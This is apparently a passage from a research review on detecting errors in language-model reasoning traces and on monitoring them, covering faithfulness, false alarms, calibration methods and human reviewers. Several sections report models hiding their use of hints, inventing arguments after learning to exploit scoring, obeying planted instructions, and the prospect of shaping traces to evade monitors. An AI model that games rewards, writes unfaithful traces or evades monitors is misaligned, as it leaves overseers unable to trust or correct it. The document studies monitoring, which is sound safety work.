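| DeepSeek-V3 (not a reasoning model) | Mathematics | 200 | 90.0% | 0.0% | 10.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Science | 438 | 39.0% | 23.3% | 37.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Science | 405 | 28.9% | 11.6% | 59.5% |

DeepSeek-R1's traces on 198 science questions average about 15 errors each. An overseer who rejected every trace with an error would probably reject most of the traces, including many with correct answers.

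An error is much stronger evidence of a wrong answer in Qwen2.5's mathematics traces, where 63% of errors lead to one. However, the split between reasoning models and others doesn't fully explain the difference, since DeepSeek-V3 left 90% of its errors unused in mathematics but only 29% in science. The paper's discussion doesn't explain this, and it lists DeepSeek-V3 among the models with few unused errors in mathematics, which contradicts the paper's table. The format of the question also matters. Qwen2.5's errors led to a right answer far more often in science than in mathematics, probably because a faulty argument can reach the correct option by luck.

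The 79.6% share of errors that went unused looks more reliable than the split of the rest between right and wrong answers. Lee, Agarwal and colleagues checked 153 of the steps that their judge had called errors, and found that 61% were clearly errors, 19% were partly wrong and 20% were not errors at all. A sound step that the judge wrongly rejects can easily lead to a right answer, so the judge's mistakes could account for much of the 6.0% of errors that appeared to do so. The researchers also annotated DeepSeek-R1's mathematics traces a second time, using GPT-5.1 instead of Google's Gemini models. The unused share barely changed, at 89.7%, but the share leading to a right answer rose from 3.7% to 9.2%, and the share leading to a wrong one fell from 7.0% to 1.1%.

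All these figures are percentages of errors, not of traces, so they don't give the chance that a trace with a flagged step has a wrong answer. A trace can contain an unused error and still fail for another reason. Models may also make more errors of every kind on hard questions, so an unused error could help predict a wrong answer without having caused it.

### Mistakes that the model withdraws

Reasoning models leave so many errors unused because they explore. If a model tries three methods and keeps the last, the trace contains the mistakes from all three, but usually only those in the last can affect the answer. Lee, Agarwal and colleagues read 30 of the unused errors to see why nothing depended on them:

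| Reason | Share |
|---|---|
| The model abandoned the approach | 40% |
| The model soon corrected the step | 33% |
| The model rejected the assumption behind the step | 10% |
| The step stated an irrelevant fact | 7% |
| The graph was missing a link, so the answer may have used the error | 10% |

In one chemistry problem, a model gave the weight of an OCH₂CH₃ group as 16 + 13 = 31, wrote "Wait", and recalculated it as 16 + 29 = 45. A detector would be right to flag the first sum, but the model based its answer on the second. Models checked a recent step like this about 19 times per trace and a finished answer about six times.

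A model's correction of a step is weak evidence that the original step was wrong. Of the steps that models explicitly corrected, 64% were already valid, compared with 84% of the replacements. The models' comments on their own steps were more informative. Steps with approving comments were valid 78% of the time, compared with 66% for uncertain comments and 46% for negative ones. An overseer could use negative comments to choose steps to check, but nearly half of those steps would be valid.

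Some false statements are deliberate. In a proof by contradiction, the model assumes the opposite of the claim it is proving and derives a contradiction. A model may also work through several cases, assuming each in turn, when only one can be true. A detector should accept the assumption and check whether the later steps follow from it. The model makes an error if it still treats the assumption as fact after that part of the argument ends.

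When a model makes a mistake and later withdraws it, a detector should report separately whether the step is wrong and whether the answer still depends on it. An overseer who only cares about the answer can ignore an error once the model has withdrawn it and everything built on it, but someone assessing how carefully the model reasons would still count it.

The second verdict requires following the consequences of the error, because a correction can be incomplete. Suppose a model solving the problem about Janet's 16 eggs writes "3 + 4 = 8 eggs used, so 8 are left". It then corrects the sum to 7 but still multiplies the 8 remaining eggs by $2, so its answer of $16 still depends on the original error. A detector that searched only for a correction would pass this trace.

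A detector that runs while the model is writing also has no access to later steps, where the model may correct an error. It can wait a few steps, which delays the warning, or flag the error immediately and later withdraw many of its flags.

PRMs often do badly on traces that recover from an error, because their training usually assumes that every step after the first error is also wrong. Lee, Lee and colleagues tested this on the *ProcessBench* traces that contain a wrong step but reach the right answer. Verifiers trained to judge steps were particularly bad at predicting that these answers were right, and they were worse at 7 billion parameters than at 1.5 billion. Verifiers trained only on whether final answers were right improved with size.

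To test whether the outcome-trained verifiers had succeeded by memorising the answers to familiar problems, the researchers replaced the steps before the final one with steps from other traces. Performance fell sharply, so these verifiers were using the earlier reasoning, even though their training had no step labels.

### Wrong answers without a visible wrong step

In principle, a trace's answer is right if its premises are true, each step follows from the question and the earlier steps, and the last step answers the question. So if a wrong answer has no flags, either the detector missed a fault or the trace left out the part containing it.

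Theron's labels are consistent with this. Given the reference solution, Claude Opus 5.5 found an error in all but 32 of about 1,800 traces with wrong answers. Information that the answers were wrong may have biased it toward finding errors, but the result suggests that a reader who knows the solution can usually find a fault in the text.

A detector can miss some faults because it checks only part of what a step does. Hegde found that 67.1% of the wrong solutions to word problems contained no false equation. One of these was the solution to the duck problem, which starts with 16 × 3 = 48. If the model had written "the ducks lay 48 eggs", a detector could compare this with the question and flag it. The equation alone doesn't mention eggs, so the detector has to infer what the model is using it for.

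When a model misreads the question, a detector may have only one step at which to catch the error. Suppose the model reads "sells the remainder" as "sells half the remainder". Every later step can follow correctly from the misreading, and under the usual rule for first errors the detector should pass those steps. If it misses the misreading, it won't flag anything. A judge that sees only the nearby steps may not have the sentence that the model misread.

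A bad plan is even harder to flag, because a plan is neither true nor false. The model could perfectly carry out the plan "Let's sort the words by their last letters." *ReasoningFlow* checks only inferences for validity, so it would find no error in the plan. The error would appear only when the model presented the resulting order as alphabetical, which is an invalid inference.

Between 24% and 51% of the errors that PRMs such as Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B reported in the *ReasoningFlow* traces were in plans or comments. Lee, Agarwal and colleagues treat these as false alarms because, by their definition, such steps can't be invalid. That may be too strict. A PRM trained on rollouts estimates the chance of reaching the right answer, so a low score on a plan could be a reasonable prediction that the plan will fail. An overseer would want that prediction but should read it differently from a claim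 that a step is false.

An agent run may fail without any single step to flag, as in the gradual failures that Rahman and colleagues found. For example, an agent might use up its time on a series of defensible choices, leaving a detector that looks for a first error with nothing definite to find.

### Traces that leave out the cause of the answer

A detector checks the written steps, but the model may have reached its answer in some other way. The graph in *ReasoningFlow* has the same limitation, because it maps how the text fits together. Lee, Agarwal and colleagues compared its links with a measure of how much the model internally depended on earlier steps. They blocked the model's attention to one step and recorded how much the probabilities of the words in a later step changed. This measure predicted the graph's links about as well as choosing the nearest steps did. An error that no later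 sentence uses might therefore still have influenced the model.

Faithfulness is the degree to which a trace reflects what produced the answer. In April 2025, Anthropic tested it by adding hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor had indicated a particular answer. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces mentioned it 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39% of the time. For more worrying hints, including one that described the answer as coming from unauthorised access to a system, the rates were 41% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 19% for DeepSeek-R1. Traces that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

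In another experiment, Anthropic rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints. The models learned to do this on more than 99% of prompts, but in most test settings they mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. They often invented arguments for the wrong option instead. In one example, the model had to choose which of red meat, dietary fat, fish and obesity increases cancer risk. The hint pointed to fish, and the model wrote a long case for it.

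A step-level detector could catch that trace without knowing about the hint, because an argument for a false conclusion has to contain a false claim or an invalid inference. Some of the models' traces switched from the right answer to the hinted one with no justification, and a detector could flag that jump too. The flag would show the mistake but not its cause, so an overseer might conclude that the model was bad at medicine when in fact it had learned to exploit the scoring.

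Correct hints are a harder case. A model could take the answer from the hint and then write a valid argument for it. A perfect detector would pass every step, and the answer would be right, but the overseer would be misled about whether the model could have answered without the hint.

The 25% and 39% figures come from Anthropic's tests of two models on artificial multiple-choice tasks that were easy enough for the models to answer without written reasoning. On harder tasks, a model may have to write down the reasoning it actually uses, so the figures shouldn't be taken as general rates of unfaithfulness.

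Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, also object to the test itself. A trace compresses a very large computation into a few sentences, so it will always omit some influences. They argue that when a trace doesn't mention the hint, it may only be incomplete. The hint could have changed the written steps, which could then have changed the answer. In that case, the trace would show part of how the model reached its answer, even though it doesn't mention the hint.

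One study tested three small models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on science and common-sense questions. By the hint-mention test, at least 80% of the traces were unfaithful in every setting. Two other tests were then applied to those traces. The replacement test swaps the whole trace for "..." and counts the trace as faithful if the answer changes. The forgetting test retrains the model to forget one step at a time and counts the trace as faithful if forgetting any step changes the answer the model gives without a trace. For Llama-3.2-3B, at least half of these traces counted as faithful under the forgetting test. Gemma-3-4B scored higher on the replacement test and lower on the forgetting test, so the tests seem to measure different things.

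Zaman and Srivastava also used causal mediation analysis, which separates a hint's direct effect on the answer from its effect through the written steps. Part of the effect passed through the steps even when they didn't mention the hint. This is encouraging for error detection, because a wrong hint that acts through the steps should often produce a faulty step.

Their other main argument is weaker. They sampled many traces per question and measured the chance that at least one of *k* traces mentioned the hint. If *c* of *n* sampled traces mention it, the estimate for one question is

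1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* traces from *n*. For the professor hint, this reached nearly 90% for Gemma with 16 traces, but it stayed below 50% for the other two models. It hardly rose at all when the hint was in metadata or marked with black squares. The high figure for Gemma is also less reassuring than it looks. If every trace had an independent 13% chance of mentioning the hint, at least one of 16 would mention it 89% of the time. An overseer who reads a single trace would still miss the hint in most cases.

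A model could also deliberately shape its trace to get past a detector. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* (2026) tested whether models have enough control over their traces to do this. Researchers gave 13 reasoning models instructions about their traces, such as avoiding certain keywords or writing only in lowercase. Compliance rates ranged from 0.1% to 15.4% across the models. Models often wrote in the trace that they were breaking the instruction, then kept breaking it.

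Larger models had somewhat more control, while longer reasoning and more reinforcement learning reduced it. One 7-billion-parameter model lost more than nine tenths of its control during training. Telling models they were being monitored raised compliance slightly. OpenAI describes the tests as a proxy because following a formatting instruction is different from hiding a motive.

These results suggest that deliberate disguise is less likely in current models, but they don't contradict the hint experiments, because a model can leave something out without fine control over its trace. Training that rewards or penalizes the trace itself could also change how much the trace reveals.

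A fuller trace doesn't always help a monitor. Exame (2026) reports a British government simulation in which a monitor missed more violations when it received the full trace along with the record of actions. But in a broader set of monitoring tests, OpenAI found that longer traces generally made models easier to monitor.

### Predicting wrong answers from the steps

Even with these gaps, the steps can help predict which answers are wrong. Xu, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Verify Step by Step for Incorrect Answer Detection?*, built a benchmark for this called R2PE. It has about 38,300 items, each with five traces from one of six older models, including GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro. The most common answer among the five counts as the model's answer, and 47% of these are wrong.

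The baseline ignores the steps and usually flags an answer if fewer than three traces agree on it. The researchers' own score also uses a small model to compare the traces in pairs and find sentences in one that another fails to support or contradicts. The combined score is

score = (agreement + consistency) / 2,

where both parts range from −1 to 1 and a score below 0 normally raises a flag. If *A* of the five traces agree, the agreement part is 2(A − 2.5)/5. Four matching answers give 0.6, so the consistency part has to fall below −0.6 to raise a flag.

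One question was about the nationality of an actor in the film *Hostage for a Day*. Four traces ended in "American" and one in "Canadian", so the baseline wrongly accepted "American". The traces differed on who the actor was, and the combined score flagged the answer.

Adding the steps raised F1 by 5.1 points on average. The largest gain was 9.8 points, on questions that require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles. Some of the gain comes from flagging more answers, because the baseline had high precision but missed many wrong answers. The area under the precision-recall curve, which doesn't depend on the cutoff, rose by about three points.

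In one set of questions, the combined score caught 68 wrong answers that the baseline had accepted, but it also flagged 53 right answers. In 14 of those 53, the traces did contradict each other, so at least one contained a mistake that didn't affect the common answer. In another seven, the traces had reached the right answer by different routes.

R2PE is indirect evidence about step-level detection, because its score measures agreement among traces, not whether each step is valid. Five traces that share a false premise could all agree. Lee, Lee and colleagues more directly compare verifiers that judge steps with verifiers that judge only the final answer. They trained scoring models and generative verifiers of each kind from the same base models.

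In mathematics, with human step labels from PRM800K, the scoring model trained on steps beat the one trained on answers, while the generative verifier trained on answers was slightly better overall than the one trained on steps. On ten-option questions from 14 fields, including law and health, the two scoring models were about equal. The generative verifier trained on steps was not competitive, and the one trained on answers was the best of the four overall.

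Lee, Lee and colleagues attribute this partly to length, since a step verifier has more chances to reject a sound step or miss a recovery in a longer trace. In their experiments, step verifiers did get worse relative to answer verifiers as traces grew. They also give a proof that a step verifier's expected squared error, measured on the logarithm of its score, grows at least in proportion to the number of steps, while an answer verifier's error has a bound that doesn't depend on length. But this result depends heavily on the assumption that the random part of the answer verifier's error stays within a fixed limit however long the trace is, so the experiments are better evidence than the proof.

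Training data explains some of the gap too. A larger Llama model wrote the step labels for the 14 fields, and scoring models trained on steps were very sensitive to errors that the researchers added to step labels in mathematics. For the generative step verifier, the researchers kept a training example only if its written check matched all the labels up to the first error, which removed many long traces. That left 94,156 examples, compared with 171,780 for the answer verifier, and the remaining traces were much shorter than those in the test. Better labels and more long examples might narrow the gap.

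A step-level flag marks a suspected error in the written reasoning, and how strongly it suggests a wrong answer depends on the kind of trace. An error in Qwen2.5's mathematics traces was about nine times as likely to lead to a wrong answer as one in DeepSeek-R1's. An overseer who wants to predict wrong answers therefore has to measure how often flags coincide with wrong answers on traces from the same model and task, and should compare the flags' predictions with those of a verifier that judges the answer directly.

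## Using flags to monitor reasoning

A monitor reports on a trace without changing the reasoning. The simplest use of its flags is to log them. A false alarm in a log does little harm, and the operator can later correct the totals for false alarms. The operator can also rank traces by score, so that a team with time to read 100 traces a day reads the 100 with the worst scores. Ranking needs no cutoff, so even a PRM trained on pairs of steps can be used.

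Withholding an answer is more serious, because a false alarm then delays or blocks a correct one. But the detector can wait for the whole trace and account for mistakes that the model later withdraws. Halting the model partway through loses that advantage, but it saves computation and can stop an agent before it acts. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) also suggest passing the trace to a stronger verifier or a person when an alarm goes off.

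A system can also halt a trace that contains no mistake. *Conformal Thinking* (2026) stops the model when it is unlikely to reach a correct answer within its budget of steps, and lets the user set the acceptable error rate.

### Mistakes and intent to misbehave

Much of the interest in reading traces comes from a different kind of monitoring, which looks for signs that a model intends to misbehave. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, proposes this use. Models that exploited a flawed scoring rule or obeyed planted instructions have written things like "Let's hack" and "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". Neither sentence is a reasoning error, so a detector that looks for false or invalid steps could pass both, while a monitor for intent would ignore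 an unintentional arithmetic error.

Both kinds of monitoring are justified for the same reason. The Transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models, can do only a limited number of calculations in sequence before it writes its next word. Longer reasoning has to go through the text, which serves as working memory. Korbak and colleagues infer that misbehaviour requiring long planning should leave evidence in the trace, and the same should be true of mistakes in long calculations. When a model can do a task without writing anything down, a clean trace is weak evidence of good intentions or good reasoning.

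The main difference from catching honest mistakes is that a model that intends to misbehave might try to avoid detection. Korbak and colleagues therefore suggest having a red team try to defeat the monitor. Error detectors are rarely tested this way, but they would need to be if an operator relied on them to catch sabotage. A deliberate mistake can look exactly like an honest one, so correctly flagging it wouldn't reveal the motive. An overseer with many traces could check whether the errors favour one outcome more often than chance would explain.

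Researchers monitoring for intent to misbehave could label individual steps and report recall and false alarms separately, as is done in error detection. This is probably even more important for intent, which should be much rarer than error, because precision tends to be low when the target is rare. Korbak and colleagues point out that even a monitor with many false alarms can help if generating a replacement response takes little compute, and this broader view of usefulness could also be applied to error monitoring.

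Rating the traces themselves would also help show whether poor detection comes from the detector or the text. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) provides a prompt that a capable language model can use to rate a trace's legibility (whether a reader can follow it) and coverage (whether it includes the reasoning needed to reach the answer). If a detector does badly on traces that rate well on both, the problem is probably the detector, but a better detector may not help much if the traces rate badly.

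### The Reasoning Safety Monitor

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Content Safety*, describe a monitor for both honest mistakes and outside manipulation. Their Reasoning Safety Monitor runs alongside the model while it writes:

1. Each time the model writes a blank line, the text since the previous one becomes a step.
2. The monitor sends the question and every step so far to a general-purpose language model, which acts as a judge. The earlier steps let the judge detect contradictions.
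3. The judge checks only the newest step against a list of nine error types. Its instructions are to ignore guesses and self-questioning, such as "Maybe X is true", and to assess only definite claims.
4. The judge returns a verdict with five fields: safe or unsafe, the type of error, its confidence from 0 to 1, a quotation of the faulty text and a short explanation.
5. If the verdict is "unsafe" and the confidence reaches a threshold set by the operator, the monitor interrupts the model. Otherwise the model carries on.

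The problem about Janet's eggs can illustrate the nine types.

| Stage | Error type | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the question | Misinterpretation | Working out how many eggs she sells instead of what she earns |
| | Missing constraint | Ignoring the four eggs for baking |
| | Symbol mapping error | Turning "$2 each" into a division by 2 |
| Reasoning | Logical fallacy | "If she baked, she has fewer than 16 eggs. She has fewer than 16, so she baked." |
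| | Calculation error | 3 + 4 = 8 |
| | Inconsistency | Nine eggs left in one step and eight in a later one |
| Managing the process | Reasoning loop | Announcing a recheck over and over without doing it |
| | Goal deviation | Turning to the price of flour |
| | Premature conclusion | Answering $18 with no working |

The last three types stretch the usual meaning of a wrong step, since a loop or a digression can consist entirely of true statements. They accounted for at most 1.7% of the errors in ordinary solutions to olympiad-level problems from *ProcessBench*, so Wang and colleagues treat them as strong signs of an attack. That may not hold for reasoning models, which recheck their work so often that some probably get stuck in loops without an attack.

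The test set has 450 flawed traces. In the first version of the paper, from March 2026, the best judge was Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which located the first error exactly in 84.88% of them. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a PRM, did so in 68.83%. In a revised version, Gemini 3 Flash did best, with 87.11%.

The revised version also tests the monitor without its list of error types, which lowered Gemini's score by 24 points. Gemini located 94% of the reasoning loops and 98% of the goal deviations with the list, but 2% and 30% without it. It could evidently recognise loops but didn't report them as errors unless the prompt listed them. This may also explain some of the monitor's lead over the PRM, since PRMs are trained to score mathematical steps, not to report digressions. Missing constraints were the hardest type for every judge. Gemini located 42% of them and the PRM 22%.

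To measure false alarms, Wang and colleagues ran the monitor on 193 sound traces from *ProcessBench*. The monitor flagged two (1.04%), and the PRM flagged seven. Because two is so few, the monitor's true false-alarm rate could plausibly be from about 0.1% to 3.7%. The benchmark's grade-school part also contains 193 sound solutions, so these may be its easiest traces. The rate on long traces could be much higher.

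#### Constructed and natural errors

Some of the errors in the 450 traces are natural, and attacks on the model caused the rest. The paper doesn't give a separate score for the natural errors. Their number is also unclear, because the first version describes sampling 50 traces from each of five sources, which makes 250. The published scores for individual error types are all multiples of 2%, which suggests 50 traces for each of the nine types.

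If so, the mix of errors in the test set is artificial. Logical fallacies and calculation errors make up about 60% of errors in the natural solutions but would be only 22% of the test set. A rough reweighting of Gemini's scores to match the natural mix still gives about 87%, because the judge does well on both the common types and the rare loops and digressions.

A more serious concern is that an error caused by an attack may be easier to find than a natural error of the same type. A model working towards a planted answer may have to write a blatantly false sum, whereas a natural calculation error in an olympiad solution may be a dropped sign in a long expression. Reweighting can't correct for this difference, but scoring the natural traces separately would show whether it exists.

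Other work gives mixed evidence on whether planted errors can stand in for natural ones. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) compared planted errors with a model's own mistakes in multiplication. The researchers took 100 traces with calculation errors, cut each one just before its first wrong step, and generated 10,000 planted errors at that point. These included nearly all the model's own mistakes. Errors in proofs would be much harder to cover, because multiplication errors take a limited number of forms. Training on the planted errors also failed to produce self-correction, even though they matched the model's own mistakes well.

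*Latent Veracity Inference for Identifying Errors in Stepwise Reasoning* (2025) developed a detector mainly on corrupted traces, then tested it on traces written by a small Qwen model. The detector still clearly outperformed a prompted baseline. Constructed errors can therefore show which of two detectors is better, even if they poorly predict how many natural errors either will find.

#### Live attacks

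Wang and colleagues also tested the monitor against two kinds of attack. The first kind steers the model to a wrong answer. These attacks succeeded between 30% and 78% of the time without the monitor, but at most 5% of the time with it. The second kind makes the model write far more than it needs to. In most of these cases, the monitor cut the output to less than its normal length.

Both results count a halted trace as a success for the monitor, although the user gets no answer. Someone who only wanted to disrupt the service would still have partly succeeded. In one case the monitor increased the total time from 42 to 50 seconds. The model was stuck in a loop that contained no blank lines, so the monitor received the whole loop as a single step, and the judge ran out of space trying to quote all of it. A limit on step length should prevent this.

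### How false alarms accumulate

If a monitor wrongly flags a sound step with probability *f*, and its mistakes are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm in a sound trace of *n* steps is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

With a false-alarm rate of 5% per step, a sound 40-step trace has an 87% chance of getting at least one flag. To keep the false-alarm rate for whole traces of *n* steps at *a*, the rate per step must be *f* = 1 − (1 − *a*)^(1/*n*). For 40 steps and a 5% limit, this is about 0.13%.

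| Steps in a sound trace | Traces flagged at 5% per step | Rate per step that keeps this to 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 0.51% |
| 40 | 87% | 0.13% |
| 150 | over 99.9% | 0.03% |

Many detectors have false alarm rates far above these limits. The committee of gpt-oss-120b runs, one of the better detectors on olympiad solutions, flagged about 14% of sound steps. A rate as low as 0.13% is also hard to confirm. To be 95% confident of it, a tester would have to run the detector on about 2,300 sound steps without a false alarm.

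In practice the mistakes are not independent. A detector that misreads some notation might flag every step in one trace and none in the next 19. Its false alarm rate would then be 5% for both steps and traces. Most detectors probably fall between this 5% and the 87% in the table, so an operator should measure false alarms on whole sound traces of realistic length instead of calculating them from single steps.

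### Flags among 10,000 traces

When errors are rare, most of a monitor's flags can be false even if its false-alarm rate per trace is low. Suppose a monitor checks 10,000 traces, of which 2% are wrong, and it flags 80% of the wrong traces and 5% of the sound ones. It would flag 160 wrong traces and 490 sound ones, so about 75% of its flags would be false.

| | Wrong | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
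| Flagged | 160 | 490 | 650 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 9,310 | 9,350 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Only 160 of the 650 flagged traces are wrong, so the precision is 25%. An operator who withheld every flagged answer would withhold about three correct answers for each wrong one.

The same monitor is very useful to a review team. A reader has to go through about 50 randomly chosen traces to find an error, but only about four flagged ones. The error rate among unflagged traces is 0.43%, compared with 2% overall. However, 40 of the unflagged traces are still wrong, and a team that reviews only flagged traces will miss them.

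### Estimating the error rate from imperfect flags

The monitor flags 6.5% of the traces, over three times the true error rate of 2%. An operator who knows the monitor's recall and false-alarm rate can correct for the difference. If *p* is the true error rate, then

flag rate = *p* × recall + (1 − *p*) × false-alarm rate,

and solving for *p* gives

*p* = (flag rate − false-alarm rate) / (recall − false-alarm rate).

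In this example, the estimate is (6.5% − 5%) / (80% − 5%), or 2%. Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. The formula doesn't use the monitor's precision, so a monitor whose flags are mostly wrong can still give a good overall estimate.

The estimate depends heavily on the false-alarm rate. Suppose the operator believes it is 5% but it has risen to 6%. The monitor would then flag 7.48% of the traces, and the formula would give an error rate of 3.3%.

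| Actual performance, when the operator assumes 80% recall and 5% false alarms | Flag rate | Estimated error rate (true rate 2%) |
|---|---|---|
| As assumed | 6.50% | 2.0% |
| False-alarm rate is 6% | 7.48% | 3.3% |
| False-alarm rate is 4% | 5.52% | 0.7% |
| False-alarm rate is 3% | 4.54% | −0.6% |
| Recall is 70% | 6.30% | 1.7% |

A ten-point error in the recall distorts the estimate less than a one-point error in the false-alarm rate, because 98% of the traces are sound. The negative estimate is at least obviously wrong, whereas the 3.3% estimate would look like a real increase in errors.

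Random variation among the 10,000 traces adds an uncertainty of about 0.6 points either way. Measuring the false-alarm rate usually adds much more, about 2.5 points if the operator uses 500 sound traces. Reducing that to half a point would take roughly 12,500 labelled traces, more than the operator is trying to monitor.

When errors are this rare, reading some of the traces is better. Reviewers could read all 650 flagged traces and a random 1,000 of the others. If they judged correctly, this would give the error rate to within about 0.4 percentage points, without assuming anything about the monitor's accuracy. Reading 1,650 randomly chosen traces would give it to within about 0.7 points.

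Changes in the error rate over time are easier to measure. If recall and the false-alarm rate stay constant, a rise of 0.75 points in the flag rate corresponds to a rise of one point in the error rate. A mistaken estimate of the false-alarm rate largely cancels out in this comparison. But a new version of the model could change the false-alarm rate, so an operator should measure it again before concluding that the new version makes more mistakes.

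### Bounding false alarms over a whole trace

An operator who has some labelled traces can keep false alarms from accumulating by choosing the cutoff on whole traces from the start. Schirmer and colleagues test a simple version, in which an alarm goes off the first time a step's score falls below a fixed cutoff. The operator runs the detector on traces labelled as sound and picks the highest cutoff that flags few enough of them. The rule adds one to both the number flagged and the total, to account for the next trace, which might also be a false alarm. For a target of 5% and 199 sound traces, the cutoff may flag at most nine, because (9 + 1) / (199 + 1) = 5%.

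This rule, called conformal risk control, keeps the false-alarm rate at or below 5% on average over possible sets of calibration traces. An operator could still get a higher rate with a particular set. A stricter rule makes that unlikely, but it uses a more cautious cutoff and usually needs more labelled data.

#### Sequential tests

A sequential test accumulates evidence from all the steps so far, whereas a fixed cutoff treats each step separately. *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (2026) explains the idea with a gambler who bets at every step against the hypothesis that the trace will succeed. The gambler starts with a wealth of 1, and the bets are fair if the hypothesis is true, so the expected wealth stays at 1. Ville's inequality (1939) then guarantees that the probability of the wealth *ever* reaching 1/α is at most α. An alarm at a wealth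 of 20 therefore goes off on at most 5% of successful traces, however long they are.

Suppose 30% of steps in failing traces get a low score, compared with 10% in successful traces, and the scores are independent. Each low score multiplies the wealth by 0.30/0.10, or 3, and each high score multiplies it by 0.70/0.90, or about 0.78. In a successful trace, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 0.78, which is 1, as the rule requires. Three low scores in a row bring the wealth to 27 and raise an alarm. One low score followed by five high ones leaves it at about 0.85, so later high scores offset an isolated low one.

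Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025), in *E-valuator*, apply this to the scores from any verifier. Real scores aren't independent, so they train a simple classifier for each point in the trace to estimate the chance of success, *g*, from all the scores so far. With π as the overall success rate, the wealth is

*M* = [(1 − *g*) / *g*] × [π / (1 − π)].

If 60% of traces succeed and the classifier gives this one a 20% chance of success, *M* is 4 × 1.5, or 6. If the probabilities were exact, no other valid bet against the hypothesis would accumulate evidence faster on average, as measured by the logarithm of the wealth.

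The probabilities are estimates, though, so Ville's inequality no longer guarantees the limit. Sadhuka and colleagues therefore replace the theoretical cutoff with one from labelled data. They record the highest *M* that each successful calibration trace reaches, then choose a cutoff that few of these values exceed, with a margin in case the calibration sample is unrepresentative. With their settings, a 5% limit needs at least 116 successful traces, and with fewer the test never raises an alarm. In their experiments, a few hundred calibration traces were enough for good results.

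One test used questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles, with the limit on false alarms set at 40%.

| Method | Failing traces flagged | Successful traces flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verifier score | 84% | 60% |
| Fixed cutoff from labelled traces | 36% | 12% |
| Sequential test | 78% | 31% |

The sequential test stays within its false-alarm limit and still catches most failures. The fixed cutoff's false-alarm rate was less than a third of its limit, so its recall is low partly because the cutoff was stricter than necessary. All of these false-alarm rates are too high for monitoring rare errors. If 2% of traces were failing, only about one in 20 of the sequential test's alarms would be correct.

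The test can also save computation by stopping traces that seem likely to fail. On competition mathematics, Sadhuka and colleagues kept 86% of the agent's correct answers while using 84% of the tokens, and the alternatives they tested did worse. The gain is small, because refusing a random 16% of the questions would have saved as many tokens and kept about 84% of the correct answers.

#### Whether the sequential test is worth it

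Schirmer and colleagues compared the same test with their fixed cutoff on competition mathematics, using a PRM's scores for traces by Claude Haiku 4.5 and Mistral-7B. The fixed cutoff caught roughly as many wrong answers as the test and raised alarms earlier, about halfway through the trace. One version of the sequential test also exceeded its limit on Mistral's traces when the limit was 5% or 10%, the settings a monitor is most likely to need.

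This conflicts with Sadhuka and colleagues' finding that the sequential test raises alarms earlier than a fixed cutoff. The two studies used different verifiers, and they may also have measured delay differently. Schirmer and colleagues averaged delay only over the failures that a method caught, so a method that catches extra failures late in the trace looks slower. Until someone resolves this conflict, the fixed cutoff seems the better starting point because it is much simpler.

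The quality of the scores matters more than the choice between these rules. When Schirmer and colleagues replaced the PRM's scores with the lowest token probability in each step, which takes almost no computation, recall fell from over 90% to about 50% at a false-alarm limit of around 30%.

Every calibrated rule also depends on new traces resembling the labelled ones. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) argues that this is difficult to justify in deployment, where users adapt to earlier responses, sources of information change and developers update the model. If traces get longer, for example, a cutoff set to flag 5% of sound ten-step traces would flag far more than 5% of sound 40-step ones, because false alarms accumulate over the extra steps.

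#### Withholding only part of a trace

The same calibration can help decide how much of a trace to trust. *Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes* (Cheung, Veeraraghavan and colleagues, 2026) describes CROP, which keeps the steps before the first suspicious score and sends the rest for review. In one example, someone has 90 cards, loses 8 and buys 14. The model correctly counts the original 90 but later gives the new total as 104, leaving out the 8 lost cards. CROP keeps the two sound steps before that line and withholds the rest.

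The operator sets a limit on how often the part of a trace that CROP keeps contains an error. With a 5% limit, CROP kept 81.6% of the steps in a set of grade-school problems, compared with 77.9% for a method that accepts or rejects whole traces. The margins of error overlap, so this gain may not be real. The limit applies to all traces together, including those with no errors. If only 2% of traces contained an error, CROP could meet a 5% limit by keeping every trace in full, so the limit would have to be well below 2% to be useful.

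### How presentation affects human reviewers

Many flagged traces go to a human reviewer, who can also miss errors or see ones that aren't there. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (September 2026), Lim, Shin and Hong tested whether the layout of the reasoning affects how often reviewers make these mistakes. They had GPT-5 answer arithmetic, factual and logic questions in six formats, and kept 27 problems that it answered correctly in all six. They then planted a single error, either a wrong calculation or a false premise, in each of 42 traces from nine of the problems.

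The 50 participants were recruited through announcements in university classes. For the error-finding task, each participant saw one problem in all six formats, some with an error and some without, and had to choose the faulty step or answer "No error".

| Format | Planted errors located | Sound traces flagged | Preferred overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 60.0% | 12.5% | 6% |
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 95.5% | 7.7% | 22% |
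| Step-by-step, chosen by vote among several attempts | 73.2% | 12.5% | 0% |
| A plan, then its execution | 57.1% | 19.2% | 26% |
| A series of subproblems | 90.5% | 20.8% | 22% |
| A general template, then its application | 52.2% | 17.4% | 14% |

Plain reasoning did best on both measures, although slightly more people preferred the format with a plan. Participants most often chose the subproblem format as best for critical evaluation and locating errors, but it led to the most false alarms. An operator who asked reviewers which format helps them most could therefore get the wrong answer.

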